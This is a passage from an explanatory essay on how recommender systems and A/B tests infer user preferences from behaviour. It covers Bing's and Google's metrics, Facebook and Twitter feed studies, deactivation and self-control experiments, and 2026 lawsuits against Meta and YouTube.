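| Dog photo | 20% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Parking argument | 5% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Raising the weight on comments from 5 to 30 moves the argument post above the dog post. The order flips when a comment is worth 15 likes. The user and the predictions are the same in the last two columns.

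The probabilities come from users' behaviour, but the company chooses the weights. The weights play a role similar to that of F in Bergson and Samuelson's social welfare function, which also could not be derived from choice data. A company may choose its weights by testing which ones raise some other metric, but then it has to choose that metric.

A ranking formula can also give an action a negative weight. Twitter's ranking code, partly published in 2023, gave a like 0.5 points, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse −369. A formula without negative weights counts an angry comment in a post's favour, just as it counts a friendly one.

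According to the documents, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments and reshares. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in 2020. Zuckerberg had justified the 2018 change by its effect on people's well-being, but the weights rewarded comments of any kind, including insults to strangers.

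### Objections from recommender researchers

By 2016, reliance on behaviour was common enough to draw criticism from within the field. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) complain that developers train and test their systems on behaviour and ignore what users say when it conflicts with what they do. They grant that behavioural data is easy to get and predicts future behaviour very well, and they quote Amatriain's judgment, based partly on his time at Netflix, that implicit signals work better "almost always".

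Their main argument concerns people who say one thing and do another. Such a person may not understand what they really want, in which case following their behaviour will serve them well. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it. If someone wants to eat better but keeps opening cake recipes, the system will show them more and count each one they open as a success.

Ekstrand and Willemsen recall that Neil Hunt, a Netflix executive, made a similar point in a 2014 speech at the field's main conference. He said that the company's key measure could not distinguish between members who get value from the service and members who are addicted to it.

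The two researchers want systems to ask users about their goals, and they offer an energy-saving recommender as an example of how a program could use the answers. It ranks actions by difficulty, from turning off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and infers how much a household can manage from what the household already does. Because the household has said it wants to save energy, the recommender then suggests something slightly harder.

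Most people do not answer when asked what they want, as the GroupLens trial showed. Ekstrand and Willemsen also offer only limited evidence that asking improves recommendations, and no general test for telling a confused user from a dissatisfied one. Their argument for asking is strongest when people's habits work against their goals, as with diet, and weaker for choosing a song. As a compromise, YouTube later began asking a small share of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It trains a model to predict those ratings for everyone else and uses the predictions alongside watch time.

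### Where the researchers got the idea

Little in this work suggests that it drew on economics. The closest thing in the early papers is a passage by Resnick and colleagues on "economic filtering", an idea from the management scholar Thomas Malone. This kind of filtering uses the costs and benefits of sending and reading messages, for example by giving mass mailings a low priority because they cost so little per reader. Konstan and colleagues describe the costs and benefits of following a prediction, but all ten of their references are to computing research.

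Joachims cites no economists in his 2002 paper. The closest he comes to social science is a 1962 textbook, *Mathematical Models in the Social Sciences*, which he cites for a way to measure the distance between two rankings. He came to compare clicked links with skipped ones because of a practical problem with search logs. In 2005, he and his colleagues supported this comparison with marketing research showing that people tend to compare options in pairs. Ekstrand and Willemsen took the word "behaviorism" from psychology and turned to social psychology and to designers who involve users in their work for alternatives.

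The methods' move from universities into companies is easier to trace. The GroupLens researchers helped found Net Perceptions to sell their system, and Konstan, Miller and Riedl obtained a patent, *System, method, and article of manufacture for utilizing implicit ratings* (2000). Laura Granka, who worked on the eye-tracking study, had moved to Google by the time Joachims, Radlinski and colleagues (2007) published a longer version, which Google partly funded with a gift.

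The people who built these systems appear to have arrived on their own at the assumption that choices reveal preferences. Joachims and his colleagues tested it more directly than most economists had, using an eye tracker and a panel of judges to check whether a click shows which result looks more relevant. But when companies adopted watch time as a metric, no comparable test supported the further assumption that watching more makes users better off.

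### Time-spent goals in court

In a 2023 complaint against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a group of US states quoted a December 2015 email in which Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase in time spent over three years among the company's goals. YouTube openly set a similar goal in 2012, a billion hours of viewing a day, and reached it in 2016.

A young woman who had used Meta's and YouTube's products since childhood sued both companies in Los Angeles, arguing that they had designed their services to be addictive. Mark Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach. YouTube argued that it was a streaming service, more like television than a social network. In March the jury found both companies liable, in what Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* calls a landmark $6 million verdict. MediaPost's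 *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn it in June.

The verdict concerns one person. It contradicts the claim that more use always makes a user better off, but a company could accept that and still believe time spent is a fair guide for most people. A time-spent goal is also weak evidence of intent to harm, since a company that sincerely believed more use made people better off would set the same goal.

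In a second trial, which began in Oakland in August 2026, four states accused Meta of designing its platforms to hook children and lying about the risks. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Béjar, a former Meta engineer, told the court that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its safety record.

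One dispute in the trial between Meta and the states was about how to interpret users' behaviour. The states' lawyer emphasised how few young people used an Instagram feature that encourages them to take breaks, and Instagram chief Adam Mosseri objected to that emphasis, according to the Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). The usage figure alone does not show whether teenagers did not want breaks, never found the setting, or wanted to stop and could not.

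The day after Mosseri testified, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states and to add child-safety measures to both platforms, ending the trial before a verdict. The settlement was for up to $16.8 billion, according to court records cited in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026).

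## A/B tests and the metric that decides the winner

When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, it also changed the standard for judging later versions of its product. Web companies usually apply such a standard through A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare their behaviour. The largest companies run thousands of these tests a year, and chatbot developers use them too.

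### From random assignment to a decision

*Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) describes how an online shop could test whether a shorter checkout page would raise sales. Software calculates a number from each visitor's ID and the name of the experiment, and uses it to assign the visitor to the old page (A, the control) or the new one (B, the treatment). The calculation gives the same result each time, so returning visitors see the same version. The shop logs what people in each group do, works out a metric such as average spending per visitor, and checks whether the gap between the groups is larger than chance would normally produce. If the new page wins, the shop shows it to every visitor.

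The overall evaluation criterion is the metric, or weighted set of metrics, that decides which version wins. Kohavi and colleagues advise companies to agree on it before the test, since anyone who looks through enough metrics afterwards will find one that moved by chance. They also recommend using a single number, so that a company has to decide once how much of one goal it will give up for another.

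The choice of metric affects how many users a test needs. Their approximate formula is

n = (4rσ/Δ)²,

where r is the number of versions, σ is how much the metric varies between users, and Δ is the smallest difference the shop wants to detect. In their example, 5% of visitors buy something and spend about $75, so average spending is $3.75 per visitor, with a standard deviation of $30. Detecting a 5% change in spending takes more than 1.6 million visitors. Detecting a 5% change in the share of visitors who buy anything takes fewer than 500,000, because that share varies less. A shop in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose the second metric even if it cares more about the first.

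### What the random split can prove

Ordinary usage records can be misleading about causes. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, whose subscribers are less likely to cancel if they have seen more crashes. This is because heavy users see more crashes and also have more reason to keep subscribing, not because crashes make people loyal. If Microsoft randomly assigned users to two versions of the software, both groups would contain about the same share of heavy users, so any difference in cancellations beyond chance would come from the software.

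The conclusion also depends on accurate logs. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a test in which new code slightly delayed people who clicked a search result, yet users seemed to click more. Several browsers cancel unfinished messages, including click reports, when someone leaves a page. The delay gave more of these reports time to arrive.

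With a random split and accurate logs, a company can conclude that the change caused the behaviour. It needs a separate argument to conclude that the behaviour shows a better product. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, warn that the first conclusion can be right when the second is wrong. In one example, the news site MSN moved a block of links higher up its home page, and the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. The content was the same, and clicks on the block rose by 74%. The rate fell because the site was now showing the block to users three times as often, including many who would never have scrolled down to it. People usually read such a fall as a sign of worse content, which would have been a mistake here.

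Unlike the consumers in Samuelson's theory, users in an A/B test don't choose between the options being compared. Each user sees one version, usually without knowing that the other exists, and chooses whether to click, buy or come back. The company infers that the version with more of this behaviour is better, but the assumption that choices reveal preferences cannot establish that users prefer it.

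An A/B test normally compares averages, so it also needs the aggregation assumption. A new checkout page can win because a few customers spend much more, even if most find it harder to use. Some people's gains can outweigh other people's losses in an average, as they can in the compensation test in welfare economics.

### Customers against the highest-paid person's opinion

Practitioners' main argument for testing is that the alternative is worse, because without a test the highest-paid person often decides. In their 2007 guide, Kohavi and colleagues call that person's opinion the "HiPPO" and urge companies to listen to customers instead. In one of their stories, the Amazon engineer Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on the contents of a customer's shopping cart. A senior marketing executive thought it would distract people from paying and forbade him to continue.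 Linden tested it anyway, and it won by so much that Amazon rushed to launch it.

Experts also fail to spot harmful changes. A shop called Doctor FootCare redesigned its checkout page and lost 90% of its revenue. The main cause was a new box for a discount code, which made customers without a code wonder whether they were paying too much. When the shop removed the box, the new page produced 6.5% more purchases per visit than the old one.

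Teams often misjudge which ideas are worth building. Only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the rate at about 10 to 20% for some measures at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and at Google. Kohavi (2013) reports in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* that more than 250 experiments were running on Bing on a typical day, and that almost every user was in about 15 of them at once.

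These figures are good evidence that employees predict metrics poorly, but not that the metrics are right. An idea that saved users time could count as a failure if the metric was time spent. The companies also mostly observe customers and decide which actions to count, rather than listening to them in the usual sense. Still, an executive's guess about what customers will do is no better a guide to their welfare than a record of what they did. The argument for testing is strongest when both sides already agree on the goal, as Linden and the marketing executive presumably agreed on selling more.

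### The Bing bug

A bug in a Bing experiment showed how badly a metric could mislead even when the test itself worked. Kohavi and colleagues report in their 2012 paper that the bug gave users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Both figures rose because the bug made Bing's search results worse. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results. Two of the executives' main long-term goals were Bing's share of all web searches and its revenue per search, so judging the experiment by those goals would have given the company a reason to keep the bug. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers leave.

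To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The following invented figures show how the total can rise while people come back less:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
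| Normal results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Worse results | 1,000 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22,800 |

The number of users is useless for choosing a winner, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session is ambiguous, because an increase may mean people need more attempts to find an answer, while a decrease may mean they gave up. Bing wanted this number to fall only if people still completed their tasks, but task completion is hard to observe. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied users will come back more often.

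Revenue still counted, but within limits. In a test that Kohavi described in 2013, Bing put extra links in its ads, which raised revenue but worsened the user metrics. Bing then showed fewer ads per search to make room for the links. Revenue still rose by tens of millions of dollars a year, and the effect on the user metrics was neutral.

### Returning is also a choice

After the bug, Bing's experimenters no longer treated every additional query or ad click as a sign of a better product. But they still inferred value from users' choices, now using return visits as the evidence.

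Return visits are better evidence of what users prefer than queries are. A person who gets a bad page of results may search again just to finish the task they started. By the next day, they know how the last search went and can use another search engine. Their choice to return is closer to the shopper's choice in Samuelson's theory, because they have a real alternative to turn down.

But people also return to a search engine for reasons other than satisfaction. Some use whatever search engine came with their computer, and someone worried about a symptom may look it up five times a day. Others have no better alternative. Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*, the law firm's summary of the US antitrust ruling against Google, says the court noted an internal study that found Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Bing had a much larger rival, so return visits to Bing were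 probably more informative about satisfaction than return visits to Google.

Kohavi and colleagues acknowledged one further assumption, that a better experience would also increase the number of users per month. Their tests could not check this, for the same reason that they left the number of users out of the criterion.

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, tested part of the link between quality and return visits by deliberately making a large commercial search engine worse. For 47 days in early 2011, about half of 2.2 million users got results from an older, less accurate ranking program. For example, a search for "yahoo email" now returned Yahoo's home page first, followed by two largely irrelevant pages.

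On the first day, users with the worse results made over 2% more queries per session than the others, and for the rest of the first two weeks they made about 1% more. Their sessions per user rose for three days and then began to fall, though the fall wasn't statistically clear until almost two weeks had passed. The definition of a session may explain part of the early rise, since someone who gives up and tries again an hour later starts a second session. Over the whole experiment, these users were active on only 0.3% fewer days than the others and were no more likely to abandon the search engine.

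Some users were affected more than that small average suggests. Song and colleagues separately analyzed about 5,000 users in each group who had made some of the searches for which the experiment degraded results most. In the group that saw the bad results, sessions per user dropped by about 5% at first and by as much as 20% later. Those people also began to use the search engine for easier tasks, such as finding the Facebook home page. A count of return visits would miss this change, because someone who comes back every day but no longer trusts the search engine with hard questions is counted the same as before.

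The experiment partly supports Bing's choice, since sessions per user eventually moved in the right direction and queries per session did not. But it shows only that much worse results reduce visits, not that every increase in visits comes from better results.

Sessions per user is also hard to measure precisely. Longer tests give more precise results for most metrics, but Kohavi and colleagues found that this was not true of sessions per user, because the differences between light and heavy users grow over time. A company needs to include more users in the test instead, and few companies have as many users as Bing.

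### Checking the metrics against judgement

Bing also paid trained raters to catch problems it would miss by looking only at users' behaviour. A post on Bing's blog explains that people who get a slightly wrong page may still find the information they need, so their behaviour won't show that a better result existed. Raters, however, have to guess what an ambiguous query means, because only the person who typed it knows whether they meant the state of Florida or the rapper Flo Rida.

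In *Measuring Metrics*, Dmitriev and Wu (2016) describe a way to test metrics. One simple metric counted a search as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on it for more than 30 seconds. If someone searched for the time in Rome and Bing displayed it on the results page, the metric counted the search as a failure because the user had no reason to click anything. Improving such answers could therefore lower the metric.

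To find faults like this, Bing assembled a collection of past experiments and labelled each one good or bad for users. To choose the label, a panel of experts and the experiment's owner reviewed the existing metrics, user studies, user comments and any other evidence. Analysts could then check whether a proposed metric agreed with the labels. Bing did not use its own launch decisions as labels, because companies launch or drop features for many reasons unrelated to users.

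Bing's analysts checked behaviour against an outside standard, as the GroupLens researchers had done when they compared reading time with ratings. Bing's standard was largely the judgement of experts, whose opinions A/B tests were supposed to replace, though a panel reviewing the evidence after a test is different from an executive guessing beforehand. Dmitriev and Wu also admit that the collection of experiments is biased, since people picked them for being interesting, and they advise analysts to repeat their checks on a random sample.

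### Advertisements and long-run habits

Google's advertising team had a problem similar to Bing's. More ads on a page bring in more money this week, but users who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore all ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this ads blindness. They call the opposite change, in which good ads make people more willing to click, ads sightedness.

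If one group in a long A/B test sees more ads, its clicks depend both on the ads currently on the page and on habits formed over the previous months. The test alone cannot separate these effects, so the researchers added a period afterward in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned.

This method produced no results until the test ended, so they devised another. One group saw version B every day. A second group also saw B, but Google picked its members anew each day from people who almost always saw version A, so only the first group was used to B. In ten such comparisons, the first group's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes these changes to the relevance of the earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked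 to.

Instead of assuming that people's ad-clicking behavior was stable, Google's researchers measured how much their own system was changing it. They used the results to build a criterion for evaluating long-term effects from short-term measurements, and over two years Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

In internal slides that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case, Google (2023) gives a formula for an ad's long-term value:

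long-term value = bid × probability of a click − β.

The bid is what the advertiser offers for a click, and β is the cost of making users less willing to click later. Suppose one ad has a bid of 5 and a 5% chance of a click, and another has a bid of 2 and a 10% chance. The first is worth more this week, 0.25 against 0.20. If β is 0.10 for the first and 0.02 for the second, subtracting it makes the second worth more in the long run, 0.18 against 0.15.

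The slides call changes in users' willingness to click ads "a user-centric quality metric", on the grounds that such changes plausibly reflect users' experience and come directly from users. Another slide says Google sets its reserves, the thresholds an ad must clear, "to maximize long term revenue". In a case study called Melting Pot, Google raised the reserves and showed far fewer ads. Revenue fell sharply, then recovered after several months.

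Google's interests overlapped with its users' here, so users got fewer bad ads. But the recovery is weak evidence of how much users benefited, because higher reserves also raise the price that advertisers pay. The criterion also counts any lasting increase in ad clicks as an improvement, even if it comes from a page design that makes ads harder to tell apart from ordinary results. Hohnhold and colleagues found page design changes much harder to understand and left them out of their models.

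Evidence from other companies also suggests that short tests understate how much ads reduce usage. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments involving 10 million people to show that users avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads on its front page. In a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, listeners who heard more ads spent fewer hours listening, and the effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have shown.

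### Economists at Google, Microsoft and Yahoo

While these methods were spreading, all three search companies employed prominent economists. Their best-known work there was on the advertising market, and each of them treated the value of a click differently.

Varian, who had studied under McFadden at Berkeley, analysed the auctions in which Google sells places for ads beside its search results. In a 2007 paper he showed how to infer from advertisers' bids what a click is worth to them. Suppose an advertiser takes the top place, which brings 100 clicks at 2 each, when the next place would have brought 80 clicks at 1.50 each. The top place costs 200 and the next one 120, so the advertiser is paying 80 for 20 extra clicks. If it is maximising profit, a click must be worth at least 4. In symbols, an advertiser that values a click at v and chooses place s over place t must satisfy

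v·xₛ − pₛ·xₛ ≥ v·xₜ − pₜ·xₜ,

where x is the number of clicks and p the price of each.

This is revealed preference reasoning from a scholar who had helped turn the theory into a practical test. It suits the data because advertisers spend money and have a fair idea of what the other places would cost. But it measures what clicks are worth to advertisers and gives no reason to think that users who click more are better off.

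Athey also worked on search advertising at Microsoft. In a model she published with Glenn Ellison in 2011, each click takes effort, and the user benefits only if the site meets their need. The best outcome for a user is to find the right site on the first click. Anyone who applied this model to Bing's bug would have treated the extra clicks as a burden on users.

Preston McAfee, who had helped design auctions of radio spectrum, led economic research at Yahoo from 2007 and later worked at Google and as Microsoft's chief economist. Much of his work at Yahoo dealt with pricing and selling display ads. He also helped run an experiment in which people were paid to sort emails and could stop whenever they liked. Some saw annoying ads as they worked, and the researchers calculated how much extra pay it took to keep those people sorting as many emails as the rest. The experiment used people's choices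 to put a price on annoyance, although its stated purpose was to estimate what publishers lose when bad ads drive users away.

None of this work assumes that people benefit from using a product more. The economists may have influenced their companies' metrics in meetings that left no public record, but the experimenters' papers cite other sources. Kohavi and colleagues trace their method to the statistician Ronald Fisher's farm experiments in the 1920s. They cite Ranjit Roy's 2001 book on experiments in industry for the overall evaluation criterion. The textbook chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu does cite Varian, but for a 2007 article on kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous small improvements.

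Revealed preference appears by name in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024), a later study of Facebook by outside economists and Meta employees. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. The researchers surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads. They offered each person a random sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a small share of the offers. They argue that because real money was at stake, the answers reflect revealed preferences and not just stated ones.

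Facebook users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the platform than those who didn't. The median price for giving up Facebook was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference small enough to be chance. An A/B test judged by time spent would clearly favor the version without ads, even though users put a similar price on both versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that time spent is probably a poor guide to how ads affect users' welfare.

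In this case, the economists' version of revealed preference counts against an engagement metric. The study could easily have missed a difference of less than about $3 a month, so its result does not show that ads are harmless. It also collected prices only from people who were still using Facebook, which left out anyone the ads had already driven away.

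## Experiments on whether engagement matches what users value

A/B tests can measure precisely how a change affects what people do, but they don't show whether people are glad they did it. To find out, economists and computer scientists asked users about individual posts, paid them to stay off social networks, and gave them tools for limiting their use.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that user modelling rests on revealed preference, which they call "a mistaken foundational assumption". In their example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. A guest who had emptied a bowl of salad would probably be happy to see more.

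Critics often blame platforms for putting profit first, but the platform in this model wants only to make its users happy. Its problem is that it can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self, called system 1, and a reflective self, called system 2. The user sees a stream of posts or videos, and whenever one appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

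- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

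If p is zero, the user leaves as soon as the reflective self wants to stop. The user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Raising q therefore increases both session length and the user's welfare.

If p is positive, the impulsive self may keep the user scrolling after the reflective self has lost interest. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. The totals are

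session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A larger p makes sessions longer and lowers their net value. The reflective self foresees this, so the user does not open the app if the net value of a visit would be negative.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and that a company tries four versions of its feed:

| Version | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
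| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test of session length would show no difference between the feed that holds interest longer and the more moreish one, although the first is worth four times as much to the user. If the company kept raising p, making the feed more moreish, sessions would grow from 5 items to 10 and then suddenly drop to zero when the user quit. Engagement peaks just before the user quits, when the user's net gain is zero.

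Moreish content can still be good for people. Suppose funnier videos raise both p and v, with v rising by 0.08 for each 0.1 increase in p. The user's net value then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 5 when p is 0.75. Session length keeps rising, from 5 items to 6 and then 8, so the company cannot tell from it when extra engagement stops helping the user.

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, which somewhat supports Bing's preference for counting return visits. But a visit shows only that the net value is above zero. The user in the example keeps coming back whether a session is worth 8 or 2.

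Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that session length alone is not enough to tell whether users are better off, but it does not measure how much real browsing resembles eating chips. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, the sort of assumption that Sugden and his co-authors questioned in welfare economics.

This criticism is more clearly connected to economics than the practice it criticises is. Mullainathan is an economist, and the paper draws on economic models of self-control by David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin.

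### Users who try to steer the algorithm

People who know an algorithm is learning from them can try to influence it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to start something and whose impulsive self decides how long to continue. In one example, an office worker wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting.

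Suppose the worker listens to 10 songs whenever they start on the singer and 4 whenever they start on calm music. If they accept every recommendation, a service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer. To change that, they must accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that offering the singer leads to fewer than 4 songs on average. Each refusal means missing some music they would have enjoyed, so refusing is worthwhile only if they care enough about later recommendations.

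Shirali calls the shortest planning horizon that makes this worthwhile the "burden of alignment". Users who plan less far ahead end up with whatever best serves the algorithm's objective. The burden also depends on other users, because the service has to distinguish the worker from listeners who do want the singer all day. Shirali finds that a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit, can shorten the necessary horizon considerably.

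If people do behave this way, a skipped song is poor evidence of dislike. The worker skipped music they enjoy to influence what came next, so the choice assumption fails even though they acted deliberately. However, Shirali's result is theoretical. It assumes that the algorithm correctly infers how users are behaving, and it does not estimate how far ahead real users plan.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

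Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether people also preferred the tweets the ranking algorithm picked.

Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and described the author's emotions and their own.

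Milli and colleagues reported the differences in units of standard deviation. A difference of 0.1 is small, and would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
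| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |

Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the newest-first feed, but they rated its political tweets lower. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tested its rankings partly by whether people came back. Instead, readers reported more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety.

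Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by choosing the ten tweets that each person most wanted from the roughly twenty collected. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than the algorithm's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. On reflection, people may therefore want to hear less from those who disagree with them. The small pool could have exaggerated this effect, because a platform with millions of tweets might find politer tweets from opponents.

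The audit shows that the algorithm's choices and users' stated wishes differ on politics, but it did not measure whether either feed made anyone's life better. It recorded each feed at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also affects the newest-first feed, because it influences whom people follow.

### Paying people to give up free services

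In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up various free services. The median price for giving up search engines for a year was $17,530, compared with $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. Most of these offers were hypothetical, but the researchers carried out some of those for Facebook, and the median price for giving it up for a month was about $48.

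Turning down real money is better evidence of preference than viewing time is, but treating the price as a measure of well-being still requires the welfare assumption.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, before the 2018 US midterm election. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. Among those who would do it for less than $102, they randomly chose some to be paid $102 to deactivate and kept the others as a comparison group.

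People who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They had demanded money to leave, but their subjective well-being rose slightly, by an average of 0.09 standard deviations on a survey index that includes happiness and life satisfaction.

This doesn't prove that the participants had made a mistake, because they may have valued news and contact with friends for reasons other than their own mood, as in Sen's cases of people who choose with more than their own welfare in mind. After the experiment, people used Facebook less and wanted less money to give it up again, which is stronger evidence that their original prices were unreliable. Either they had overestimated how much they would miss it, or a month away had weakened a habit. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures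 may overstate how much consumers gain from Facebook.

Newer experiments found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and co-authors, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

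All these estimates apply to people who agreed to leave for a few weeks around an election. The 2020 study's well-being result excludes anyone who wanted $102 or more to leave, and those people may benefit most from Facebook. Participants also knew they had left, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Each person left while most of their friends stayed.

### Setting limits on one's own use

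People who act on impulse might pay to have an option taken away, though in standard consumer theory nobody would, since they could ignore it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) looked for this behaviour in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

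The app let a random group of participants set daily limits, which took effect the next day and in most cases could not be overridden immediately. The researchers encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, but did not pay them to do so. In this group, 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept using the limits through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with access to limits averaged 22 minutes a day less use than the control group, or 16% less. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

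In a separate random draw, some participants were offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During that time they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Some of their earlier use had evidently been a habit created by using the apps, contrary to the stability assumption.

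The researchers combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed 22 minutes, but the model also includes the long-run effect of habit, since someone who scrolls less today will want to scroll less next month. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions about how demand and habits work, but most of the alternatives they tried made it larger.

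Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A platform would therefore be wrong about many of its users if it treated either all or none of their viewing as overuse.

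They also estimated that, under simplifying assumptions, overuse costs each person about $4.62 every three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to Americans range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore use a service more than they would like and still gain from having it, though the larger figures rely on the kind of valuation that the deactivation experiment called into question.

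Subjective well-being rose modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations among people paid to cut back and by 0.04 among those offered limits, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from better concentration. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero.

These estimates count time as excessive if people would have ruled it out in advance. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit on Monday and wants a full hour on Tuesday has made two conflicting choices, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would not determine which one serves them better. Allcott and colleagues side with Monday's choice. Their best evidence is that most people kept their limits for weeks, although they could have removed them for the following day at any time. But the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, the pandemic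 had just begun, and they had set their limits with guidance from the surveys, so a limit feature buried in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect.

The 2026 summary also suggests how to distinguish engaging features from addictive ones, since both increase the time people spend. People who can choose in advance will want to allow themselves more of a feature that is merely engaging and to restrict one that is addictive. An ordinary A/B test cannot distinguish them because it records only what people do once the feature is in front of them.

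### Students who would pay to shut TikTok down

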